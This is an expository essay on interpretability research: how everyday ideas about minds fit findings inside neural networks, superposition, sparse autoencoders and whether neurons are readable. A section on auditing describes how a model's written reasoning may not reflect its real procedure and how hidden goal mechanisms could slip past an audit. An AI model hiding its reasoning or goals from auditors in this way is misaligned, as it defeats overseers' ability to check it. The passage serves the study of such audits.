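# Interpretability findings that do not fit everyday ideas about minds

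## Everyday ideas about minds and what researchers look at inside a network

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. One unit inside it makes the model more likely to output the word "John" both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. No everyday concept connects the two, and Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, note that an automated description of what activates the unit does not mention John.

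Researchers who look inside neural networks often find parts that the ordinary way of talking about minds would not have led them to expect. Philosophers call this way of talking folk psychology, which means explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires, intentions, reasons and plans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives as a typical rule that someone who wants X and believes that doing Y is the best way to get X will tend to do Y, barring certain conditions. Much moral, legal and clinical practice relies on such explanations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997).

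People who explain behaviour this way usually take for granted that a concept is one thing, so that a person uses the same concept of a cat whether they see one in a photograph, hear one behind the door or read a sentence about cats. They also tend to assume that reasoning goes in steps the reasoner could report, and that beliefs and goals are distinct states, each able to cause action.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, spell out the assumption about beliefs and goals. They say folk psychology treats these states as functionally discrete (a person can gain or lose one at a time), as having meaning, and as causes of behaviour. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she could do either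 at the office. On the common-sense view, she might go only because she wants to talk to the assistant, even though she also wants to send e-mail. The same view applies to inference. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel where the butler claims to have stayed is closed, and that the train he claims to have taken no longer runs. He could infer from either fact that the butler is lying, and there is normally assumed to be an answer to the question of which one he actually used.

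Some reasons to doubt everyday ideas about minds don't depend on neural networks. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson questioned how reliable people's introspection is. Philosophers also disagree about how much folk psychology commits anyone to. Jerry Fodor treated it as a theory about real inner items that cause behaviour. Daniel Dennett defended the "intentional stance", on which ascribing beliefs is a quick way of predicting what a system will do, and the beliefs are about as real as centres of gravity. The choice between these views affects what a strange finding inside a network can show. A network with no discrete belief-like parts has no beliefs on Fodor's view, but on Dennett's it can still have them if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well.

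### From text to activations

Most current language models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains how transformers work by following a single token (a word or piece of a word) through the model.

The model first converts each token into a long list of numbers, called its embedding, which contains general information about the token and its position but nothing about neighbouring tokens. The list then passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds its output to the numbers. Researchers call this running list the token's residual stream.

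A block contains two layers. The attention layer fetches information from earlier tokens. It consists of several attention heads working side by side. Each head computes a query from the current token and a key from each earlier one, scores how well they match, and copies information across in proportion to the score. This is how the stream for "bank" comes to carry the sense of a riverbank when "water", "mud" and "fish" stand nearby. The other layer, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works within one token's stream. It combines what attention has fetched ("Golden Gate" and "bridge", say) and adds associated facts, such as that the bridge is in San Francisco. If $x$ is the residual stream of one token at the start of a block, then

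$$x' = x + \text{attention}, \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

Both layers only add to the stream. After the last block, the model turns the stream into a score for every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token from them.

An activation is the number, or list of numbers, that some part of the network outputs on a given input. The parts that matter most in the current debate are neurons, which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define as the hidden units of the MLP layers. A neuron outputs one number for each token. That number scales a fixed vector belonging to the neuron, and the result is added to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). With activations $a_i$ and output vectors $w_i$, the whole layer adds $\sum_i a_i w_i$. A neuron can therefore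 be described by which inputs activate it or by what it adds to the residual stream, and the two descriptions may look quite different. The automated description of the "John" neuron covered only the inputs that activate it.

### Features and circuits

Neurons, heads and layers are parts of the architecture that engineers chose, and they may not be the best units for describing what the network has learned. Much of the field has therefore looked for other kinds of units.

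A feature is a property of the input or of the planned output that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. If we picture the residual stream as a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, then the further the point lies along the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, the more prominent the bridge is in what the network is processing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found such a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that it responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and that it reached its highest values only when the bridge was present. The researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned list. They expected to need such a tool because of superposition, the hypothesis that a network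 stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use the word "feature" both for the thing inside the network (a neuron, a direction) and for the property it represents (a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge). Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. Two researchers who argue over whether a model "has a deception feature" may be arguing about whether anything inside it tracks deception, or about whether a single part does. Evidence that something tracks deception need not be evidence that a single part does.

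A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. A simple example, the induction head, completes repeated patterns. Suppose a text has mentioned Michael Jordan once and now reaches "Michael" again. An early attention head has marked the first "Jordan" as the token that comes after "Michael". A later head matches the new "Michael" against that mark and copies "Jordan" forward, making "Jordan" the likely next token. The circuit works just as well on random strings as on names.

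### Finding a correlate and showing that it matters

If a researcher suspects that a model represents some property, the simplest test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the model's activations. The researcher labels a set of examples, runs them through the model, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the property is present in activation $x$ and negative when it is absent.

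Othello-GPT, a small transformer, was trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had looked for linear encodings of "black" and "white" discs and failed to find them. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg then trained 64 probes, one for each square, to read "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the standpoint of the player about to move. These probes recovered the board almost perfectly. The network did represent the state of the game, but it encoded discs by whose they were rather than by color.

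A successful probe shows that the information is available in the activations, but the network may not use it. Goedecke gives a human parallel in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*. Goedecke reads too little German to recognise verbs. A mind-reader fluent in German could still use Goedecke's reactions to various letter combinations to assemble a pattern that fires at every German verb, but the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. By the same reasoning, the more powerful a probe is, the less anyone can learn about the model from its success. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore want researchers to treat probes as a source of hypotheses and to test those hypotheses by intervening on the network. They also note that a probe can only find a concept that somebody has already defined and labelled,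 a limit that matters a great deal for strange findings.

Interventions include ablation, which switches off part of a network to see what changes. Patching replaces an activation with one from another prompt. A researcher might insert activations from "the capital of Italy is" while the model processes "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. Steering adds to or changes activations to alter the model's behaviour. The Othello researchers pushed the activations for one square from "mine" towards "empty", and the model's moves changed to match the edited board. When Anthropic amplified the bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model kept bringing conversations round to the bridge, and named it when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

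If ablating part of a network leaves its answer unchanged, that part may still have been in use, because the network could have several routes to the same answer. Similarly, Alice would have gone to the office even without her wish to send e-mail, because she also wanted to see her assistant.

### Three kinds of mismatch

With these tools in hand, it is possible to say more exactly how a finding can fail to fit everyday ideas.

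Sometimes a unit in a network does not match a concept. The "John" neuron is a mild case, since its contribution is easy to describe from its output. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to inputs that look unrelated to a human observer. Sharkey and colleagues write that attention heads show the same trait, and that some representations may span several layers. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. They compare it to an animal, which biologists study as organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. If they are right, a unit that matches no concept may only mean that the researcher divided the network in an unhelpful way.

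A model's procedure sometimes differs from a person's, and sometimes from the model's own account of it, and either can happen without the other. Sharkey and colleagues cite image models that recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Language models often run several rough methods at once, as when Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of the total with separate calculations of its final digits. Experiments have also found that a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer, does not always reflect what produced the answer.

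Sometimes a mental-state word such as "belief", "knowledge" or "goal" picks out several mechanisms, or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first case with the word "weed". Weeds exist, but the category groups together plants that botanists have reason to keep separate. The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued that "emotion" is like this in human psychology, and Edouard Machery made the same case about "concept", which he thinks covers at least three different ways of storing information. A word that picks out nothing is more like "demon", which medicine dropped from its explanations. Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 that beliefs would be dropped too if a certain kind of neural network turned out to be the right model of human memory, because such a network stores every proposition across all its connections, with no separate part for each. Critics replied that a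 finer analysis could still identify the stored item that was causally responsible, or that folk psychology never required separate parts. Both replies could also be made about language models.

A network could show any one of these mismatches without the others. For instance, its features might all have plain English names, but it might combine them in a way no person would.

### What this means for someone checking a model's goals

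An audit is a structured investigation of whether a model has goals or tendencies that its developer did not intend. Much of what auditors look for is defined in terms of mental states. Williams and colleagues set out the standard philosophical account, on which deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief and lying means asserting something one does not believe. An auditor can therefore detect lies from a model's activations only if the model has beliefs, or something close to them. Auditors could instead define deception by its effects on users, but they would then have little reason to look inside the model.

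Each mismatch can mislead an audit in a different way. If a part labelled "flattery" also does unrelated work, an alarm attached to it will go off when there is no flattery, and removing it will break something else. If the model's written reasoning does not reflect the procedure behind its answers, an auditor can read all of it without noticing a problem. Words for mental states are the hardest problem. If "the goal" is several mechanisms, an auditor may find one, disable it and pass the model while the others keep producing the same behaviour. If no single state corresponds to the word, the auditor will find nothing, even though the behaviour may be just as harmful.

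Researchers can make some progress without settling whether a model has goals. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a finetuned model (one that has had further training for a special purpose) with the same neuron in the original, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the extra training had put there. But a hidden behaviour is narrower than a goal, which would also lead the model to act in situations that nobody has tested.

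### Four views of the mismatch

Researchers disagree about how poorly everyday concepts fit what happens inside networks, and most hold something close to one of four views. The superposition view is that networks represent recognisable concepts but pack many of them into few neurons, so researchers have to separate them before they can read them. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that neurons were readable all along and only seemed muddled because of flawed architectures and weak tools. A third approach sets aside the internal mechanisms and asks whether psychological terms fit at a coarser level. Smolin and Wilder (2026) do this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, showing that a single inferred degree of belief predicts a capable model's answers to many differently worded questions. The fourth view is that networks use concepts people have no words for.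 Sharkey and colleagues take this possibility seriously, partly because networks can predict a protein's structure from its sequence, which no human can do.

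## The view that networks pack many concepts into few neurons

The tidiest way for a network to store concepts would be to give each one its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout.

Some neurons in real networks come close to representing a single concept, but many don't. One neuron in a vision model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Elhage and colleagues thought that neurons with one clear meaning were rare in large language models. A year later, Bricken and colleagues concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for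 human understanding.

People who hold the superposition view think that networks represent recognisable concepts, but far more of them than they have neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about people with only a modest public presence, whose names presumably appear in well under one in a million tokens. A neuron reserved for such a person would be inactive almost all the time. If training can get thousands of rarely used concepts to share neurons, the model will predict text better, and each neuron will appear to respond to a jumble of unrelated things.

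### A model small enough to check

Nobody knows in advance which features a language model has, so Elhage and colleagues built a toy model whose features they had made up. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. In the interesting cases the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent (zero) most of the time. When present, a feature takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then tries to rebuild it:

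$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction in which the model stores feature $i$. Training reduces the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Written out for a single feature $j$, the rebuilt value is

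$$x'_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_j\rVert^2 x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (W_j \cdot W_i)\, x_i + b_j\Big).$$

The sum in the middle is interference from the other features. It vanishes if all the directions are perpendicular, but only $m$ perpendicular directions fit into $m$ dimensions, so the model must either drop some features or have interference. Without the ReLU, storing more than $m$ features never helps. With the ReLU, whether it helps depends largely on how often the features occur.

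*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a model might store two features, A and B, in one dimension. Suppose each is present (with value 1) with probability $p$, independently of the other. If the model stores A and ignores B, it makes an error of 1 whenever B is present, so its average error is $p$. It could instead store them in opposite directions, as $h = A - B$, and read a positive number as A and a negative one as B. This fails only when both are present, which happens with probability $p^2$. They then cancel and the model misses both, so its average error is $2p^2$. Sharing gives a lower average error whenever $p$ is below a half. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the average error is 0.05 when the model ignores B and 0.005 when the two features share the dimension.

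Without the ReLU, the best linear readout of the same stored number recovers only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

When Elhage and colleagues varied how rare and how important the features were, the trained models switched rather sharply between dropping a feature, making it share dimensions with other features, and giving it its own dimension. Researchers from Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced some of the main results. Superposition doesn't guarantee that a model stores every feature. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which the stored features overlap and the model still loses others.

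### Five features in two dimensions

With five features, two dimensions and each feature present 5% of the time, the best solution that Elhage and colleagues found is a regular pentagon. Each feature can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 from a common centre, with neighbouring arrows 72° apart. The overlap between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for non-neighbours. In this example, every feature has a bias of −0.309, just enough to cancel the overlap from one neighbour, and every feature that is present has the value 1.

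| Features present | Reading for each of them | Readings for the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 − 0.309 = 0.691 | 0 for all four |
| Two neighbours | 1 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 1 | 0 for all three |
| Two non-neighbours | 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into 0 | 0.309 for the feature between them, 0 for the other two |

When a single feature is active, the model recovers it at reduced strength and recovers no others. When two neighbouring features are active, they reinforce each other and the model recovers both perfectly. When two non-neighbouring features are active, they cancel each other, and the model instead outputs a weak value for the feature between them, which was not active.

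That last result would be a serious problem if it happened often, but it is rare. When each feature appears in 5% of inputs, about three inputs in four contain no feature, one in five contains exactly one, and only about one in a hundred contains exactly two non-neighbours. The models that Elhage and colleagues trained also made the arrows slightly longer than 1 to make up for the weakening. With a length of about 1.2 and a bias of about −0.45, a single feature comes back as exactly 1, but two neighbours that appear together each come back as about 1.45.

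### Why a large network has more room

Two dimensions are cramped. In a space of many dimensions, the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If $n$ arrows of length 1 share $m$ dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them cannot be smaller than

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}},$$

which approaches $1/\sqrt{m}$ when $n$ is much larger than $m$. For a thousand dimensions that is about 0.03, and random directions typically overlap by about that much anyway. The non-neighbours in the pentagon overlap by 0.809.

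Networks are more tightly limited in how many features can be active together than in how many they can represent in total. Shi and colleagues review a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues about networks that must read back any $k$ active features with one fixed linear map. The width they need grows almost with the square of $k$, but only with the logarithm of the total number of features. A network could therefore add a great many concepts with little extra width, while doubling the number active at once would take nearly four times the width. A method that solves a new optimisation problem for each input could need a width only roughly proportional to $k$, but a single layer of a network can't run such a method.

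Storing concepts is also easier than computing with them, but Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of up to 100 sparse features with only 40 neurons, with some error. This led them to suggest that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger ones in which every concept has its own neuron. If they are right, the everyday expectation of one unit per concept is roughly true of the larger network. Researchers could see this by recovering the larger network from the real one.

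### How much of this happens in language models

The theory predicts that rarer features should share neurons more. In the vision model InceptionV1, mixed neurons are more common in the later layers, which represent rarer things such as floppy ears. The toy models also tend to overlap features that never occur together, because those can't interfere with each other. That would help explain why one neuron can respond to things as unrelated as Korean text and HTTP requests, which rarely appear in the same sentence.

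Superposition may also explain why larger language models make steadily smaller errors. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) argues that if a model stores every feature with some overlap, the squared overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/m$ as the width $m$ grows, so the error should too. Four families of open models fit this prediction. The evidence is somewhat indirect because, as Shi and colleagues note, the test treats each token as a feature and looks only at the final part of the model, where it scores possible next tokens. The test did not measure the middle layers, where the more abstract concepts are likely to be.

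Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence of superposition on their own, since a network can have them without it. For example, if two features are perpendicular to each other but at 45° to the neurons' axes, each feature will activate both neurons, even though the features don't overlap and a rotation can separate them. Mixing can also arise by chance at the start of training and persist, even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

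Bricken and colleagues found another cause of mixed neurons, which respond to several concepts, when they tried to build networks without superposition. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons were still mixed. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron with two meanings.

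Better evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review. In the early layers of language models, individual neurons responded to a compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons distinguished it almost perfectly from other combinations of its tokens. This is the pattern we would expect if features share neurons, but the experiment didn't show that the layer held more features than neurons. Superposition is certain in toy models and likely in large ones, but Shi and colleagues find that nobody has measured how much of the mixing in a trained model comes from superposition rather than the other causes.

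### From neurons to learned features

After their attempts to build a cleaner network failed, Bricken and colleagues turned to recovering the features from an ordinary one. Their tool was the sparse autoencoder, and they call its learned list of directions a dictionary. If $x$ is the activation and each direction $d_i$ has length 1, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i),$$

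and training minimises the average of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalises activity, so most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that if the network builds its activations from a few features at a time, minimising the loss will recover those features. Bricken and colleagues chose a fairly weak method because a stronger one might find features that the network itself cannot use.

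"Towards Monosemanticity" (2023) applied dictionary learning to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The paper describes dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 entries and examines one with 4,096 in detail. Many of that dictionary's entries had one clear meaning and matched no single neuron.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a commercial model. They used activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet and dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The Golden Gate Bridge direction came from the largest dictionary.

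To check a label, the researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well it matched about a thousand pieces of text that activated the entry, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations nearly always matched the label, while weak ones were vaguer. The researchers found it much harder to measure whether an entry activates every time its concept appears. A label can therefore pass this test and still describe only part of what the entry responds to, or miss cases it should cover.

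The researchers also tested some entries by experiment. One entry fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python code, and again in C and Scheme, but ignored the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fired on division by zero and other kinds of invalid input, so they labelled it "code error". When they set it to three times its normal maximum on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they set it far below zero on faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

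Another entry was active on the names of functions that add numbers, including functions that add only by calling another function. Forcing it on made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. These experiments are the best evidence in the 2024 work because the labels were based on what activated the entries, yet also correctly predicted the effects of forcing the entries on where they had been inactive. But the experiments cover only a small, hand-picked sample from several million entries.

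### Splitting and absorption

When researchers make a dictionary larger, an entry from the smaller one often splits into several. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tests for this by predicting a word's first letter from the dictionary entries. If two entries together predict the letter much better than the best single entry, the feature for that letter has split. In one of Google's dictionaries for its Gemma models, the feature for L had split but the one for N had not.

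Splitting could be harmless, since people also divide general concepts into narrower ones, but absorption is worse. Suppose a dictionary has one entry for words that begin with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active on "lion", but the loss penalises activity. Training can reduce the penalty by mixing some of the "begins with L" direction into the "lion" entry and leaving the general entry off. The general entry then looks like a detector for words beginning with L but fails on "lion", which nobody could guess from its label. An alarm based on a "deception" entry could miss cases in the same way. Scaling up made the problem worse, since wider and sparser dictionaries showed more absorption.

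The main fix is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian dolls. It trains nested dictionaries of increasing length, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. If only the longer dictionaries contain a specialized entry for "lion", the general entries in the shortest one still have to cover it. Shi and colleagues report that this cut absorption of first letters in Gemma 2 2B from 0.49 to 0.05, while the share of variance explained fell by two percentage points. On board games, where researchers know the right features, the same design did no better than competing designs. It has largely fixed one measured symptom, but it may not find truer features.

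### What the reconstruction leaves out

The Claude dictionaries left up to 35% of the variance unexplained, which may be noise or may be something the model needs. In 2024, OpenAI tested the effect of this kind of loss by replacing some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a 16-million-entry autoencoder. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Because the reconstructions lose so much of the model's ability, the autoencoder's list of concepts can't be a complete account of how the model works.

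One reply is that autoencoders were trained on the wrong objective. Squared error rewards a dictionary for copying whatever varies most, even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues describe an ordinary autoencoder that used 593 entries on a cluster around one highly variable direction, although disturbing that direction hardly changed the model's output. Braun and colleagues instead trained autoencoders to preserve the output, and one of these used only two entries for the same cluster. Their method also cut the damage to the model's predictions by more than half. But when they trained on the output alone, the entries differed from one run to the next, and the model could reach the same answer through a different computation.

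An autoencoder describes an activation at one point in the network but not how the network gets from one activation to the next. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a sparse list of features, so researchers can trace which features affect which others. Many attribution graphs, which show how features influenced other features on a single prompt, are built from transcoders. Transcoders make errors too, and the graphs include these errors as separate nodes, which shows readers how much of an answer the named features fail to explain.

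*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits the network's weights instead of its activations. The toy model is a natural test because the right answer is known. Each column of $W$ should come out as a separate part that matters only when its feature is present. According to Shi and colleagues, as of September 2026 researchers had shown such methods working only on a smaller scale than autoencoders.

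### How many features there are

The 1 million and 34 million in the Claude work are dictionary sizes that the researchers chose before training the dictionaries, not counts of Claude's concepts. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of ten million tokens. When Google released dictionaries for Gemma, it gave a similar warning that 30 million entries would not establish that there are 30 million features.

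Defenders of the superposition view can answer that a larger dictionary is like a stronger microscope, which shows finer detail. Templeton and colleagues found a regular relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be to include it. But a stronger microscope should leave the coarse picture intact, and absorption shows that a larger dictionary sometimes doesn't. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it significant that similar features appeared in different models.

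Tests in which the true features are known are less encouraging. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders one dictionary entry per feature. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three out of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The features they recovered were almost all among the most common.

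The fourth design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input. It recovered 43% of the features in this realistic test, and 99.9% when all the features were equally common. So the failure isn't inevitable, and the choice of autoencoder matters a great deal. But the features TopK missed in the realistic test were mostly rare ones, which superposition theory implies are the most likely to need separating.

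### Readable features in random networks

Perhaps the most awkward result comes from untrained networks. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced language models' weights with random numbers and trained autoencoders on the resulting networks. A language model described each autoencoder entry, and the researchers scored each description by how well a model could use it to tell which tokens activated the entry. In many settings, especially with larger models, entries from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. Scores fell close to chance, as they should, when the researchers fed the network fresh random numbers for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

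A likely explanation is that text is made up of things that occur rarely, and a random network preserves much of that structure. An entry that fires on a single word is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about the word. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Entries in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

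Some dictionary entries do partly defend autoencoders. An entry for errors in code that works across three programming languages is very different from a single-word detector, and nobody has found one in a random network. But a dictionary's average readability score can't show that the network uses the entries. Automatic labels can also be wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) examined the entries that best predicted the answers in various classification tasks, and found some that were mislabelled and others that seemed unrelated to the task.

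Korznikov and colleagues ran a similar check on trained language models, making parts of the autoencoder random. These versions came close to fully trained ones on readability (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted editing of what the model knows (0.73 against 0.72). The mildest restriction still leaves room for learning. It keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but the direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to that point, which is a very large overlap in a space of more than two thousand dimensions. However, versions whose directions never moved also remained competitive, and this room for learning can't explain their results.

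Researchers therefore have less confidence in sparse autoencoders in 2026 than they did in 2024, and disappointing results on safety tasks have added to their doubts. Sparse autoencoders still find concepts that nobody thought to look for, and an experiment on a particular entry can confirm that it does what its label suggests. Each entry is a candidate for one of the network's features and needs its own test. The method also assumes that every feature is a single direction, but some apparently are not.

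These results also weaken part of the original case against neurons. When Templeton and colleagues compared 100 random dictionary entries with 100 random neurons, Claude 3 Opus could explain the entries much better. The researchers found the same pattern when they examined 50 of each themselves, and 82% of the entries they checked had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. But if entries from a random network are also easy to explain, some of that advantage may come from using a very long list that is mostly inactive. The comparison shows that dictionary entries were easier to label than neurons with the tools of 2024, but not that the neurons were unreadable, which is the claim Cammarata disputes.

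## The view that neurons were readable all along

A neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and car fronts, and it became the standard example of a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on circuits in image models that Nick Cammarata co-wrote, helped make it famous. In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published an essay arguing that he and his colleagues had misread the neuron, as well as the circuit that first persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He thinks most neurons in current models can be understood as they are, without a sparse autoencoder to untangle them.

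Cammarata calls neural networks "already clean" in the essay's title. He means that a neuron can have several jobs, but they are nearly always related, and a person who looks closely enough can see how. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car among the dogs

To find out what a neuron in an image model detects, researchers often have a program adjust an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. Gao (高) (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how this method produced misleading pictures for InceptionV1. The model had learned from photographs that included a great many cats and dogs, and the program tended to add whiskers and fur to whatever shape the neuron was actually responding to, which made the picture look like an animal.

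Cammarata's team kept the program closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron and also looked at which images lower the neuron's value most. They concluded that the neuron detects V shapes, including the pointed face of a fox, flames, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its value.

Reading the neuron as a V-shape detector covers more cases than reading it as a detector for cats and cars, which doesn't explain why it responds to flames. It also makes the neuron much less strange, because a V shape is an ordinary concept, although researchers were looking for an object. Plain drawings of Vs and circles, with no animal or vehicle in them, would test this reading more directly.

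The other example matters more for the theory. *Zoom In* showed a car feature in one layer that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found the circuit in 2019, took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover "car" from that combination. Cammarata now writes that "nothing reads that combination".

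His team traced the circuit and switched off parts of it. According to Gao, they found that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and has two matching sides. The old method had produced pictures full of dogs because dogs outnumber cars in the training photographs. A car seen from the front activates these neurons for the same reason a dog does, and their output goes to both the circuits that classify cars and those that classify dogs.

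Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. Losing this example leaves a real gap in the case for superposition, but it isn't evidence against the theory. The toy models still show that networks can store features this way when doing so helps. The language-model neurons that jointly pick out a compound word are also a better candidate for superposition than the dog neurons were.

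### Recursive generalisation

Many neurons look as if they pack unrelated things together. Cammarata attributes this appearance to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new functions from old ones. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron wouldn't know why it detects both "iy" and "do it yourself".

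Superposition and recursive generalisation make different predictions about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, the features best suited to sharing a neuron are ones that rarely occur together, and many other pairings would have worked about as well. Knowing one of a neuron's features is therefore almost no help in guessing the others, whereas under recursive generalisation it is a good clue to the rest.

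One problem with this theory is that people can find a connection between almost any two things. Gao illustrates the idea with a neuron that responds first to yellow rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If the theory allows that many steps, it is hard to think of a pair of concepts it would rule out. Watching a neuron during training would give better evidence, because the steps should appear in that order if the theory is right.

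Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with its original design, which still produces messy late layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. Their responses seemed to be spreading a little too far into neighbouring features. This is the right kind of evidence, but he both chose the neurons and judged which features counted as neighbouring.

An example from Bricken and colleagues also gives a reason to expect some unrelated pairings. With one on-off neuron and four situations, the model does better if the neuron fires for two situations instead of one, whether or not the two are related. Recursive generalisation would have to show that training reaches related pairings first and that the model then gains little from changing them.

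### Retraining the image model

Researchers once thought they could understand only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the field's favourite test case. Cammarata trained a version of the same size, on the same data, with architectural improvements made since 2014. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. If he is right, most of the difficulty in interpreting InceptionV1 came from its poorly trained deep layers and from weak tools that made those layers look worse than they were.

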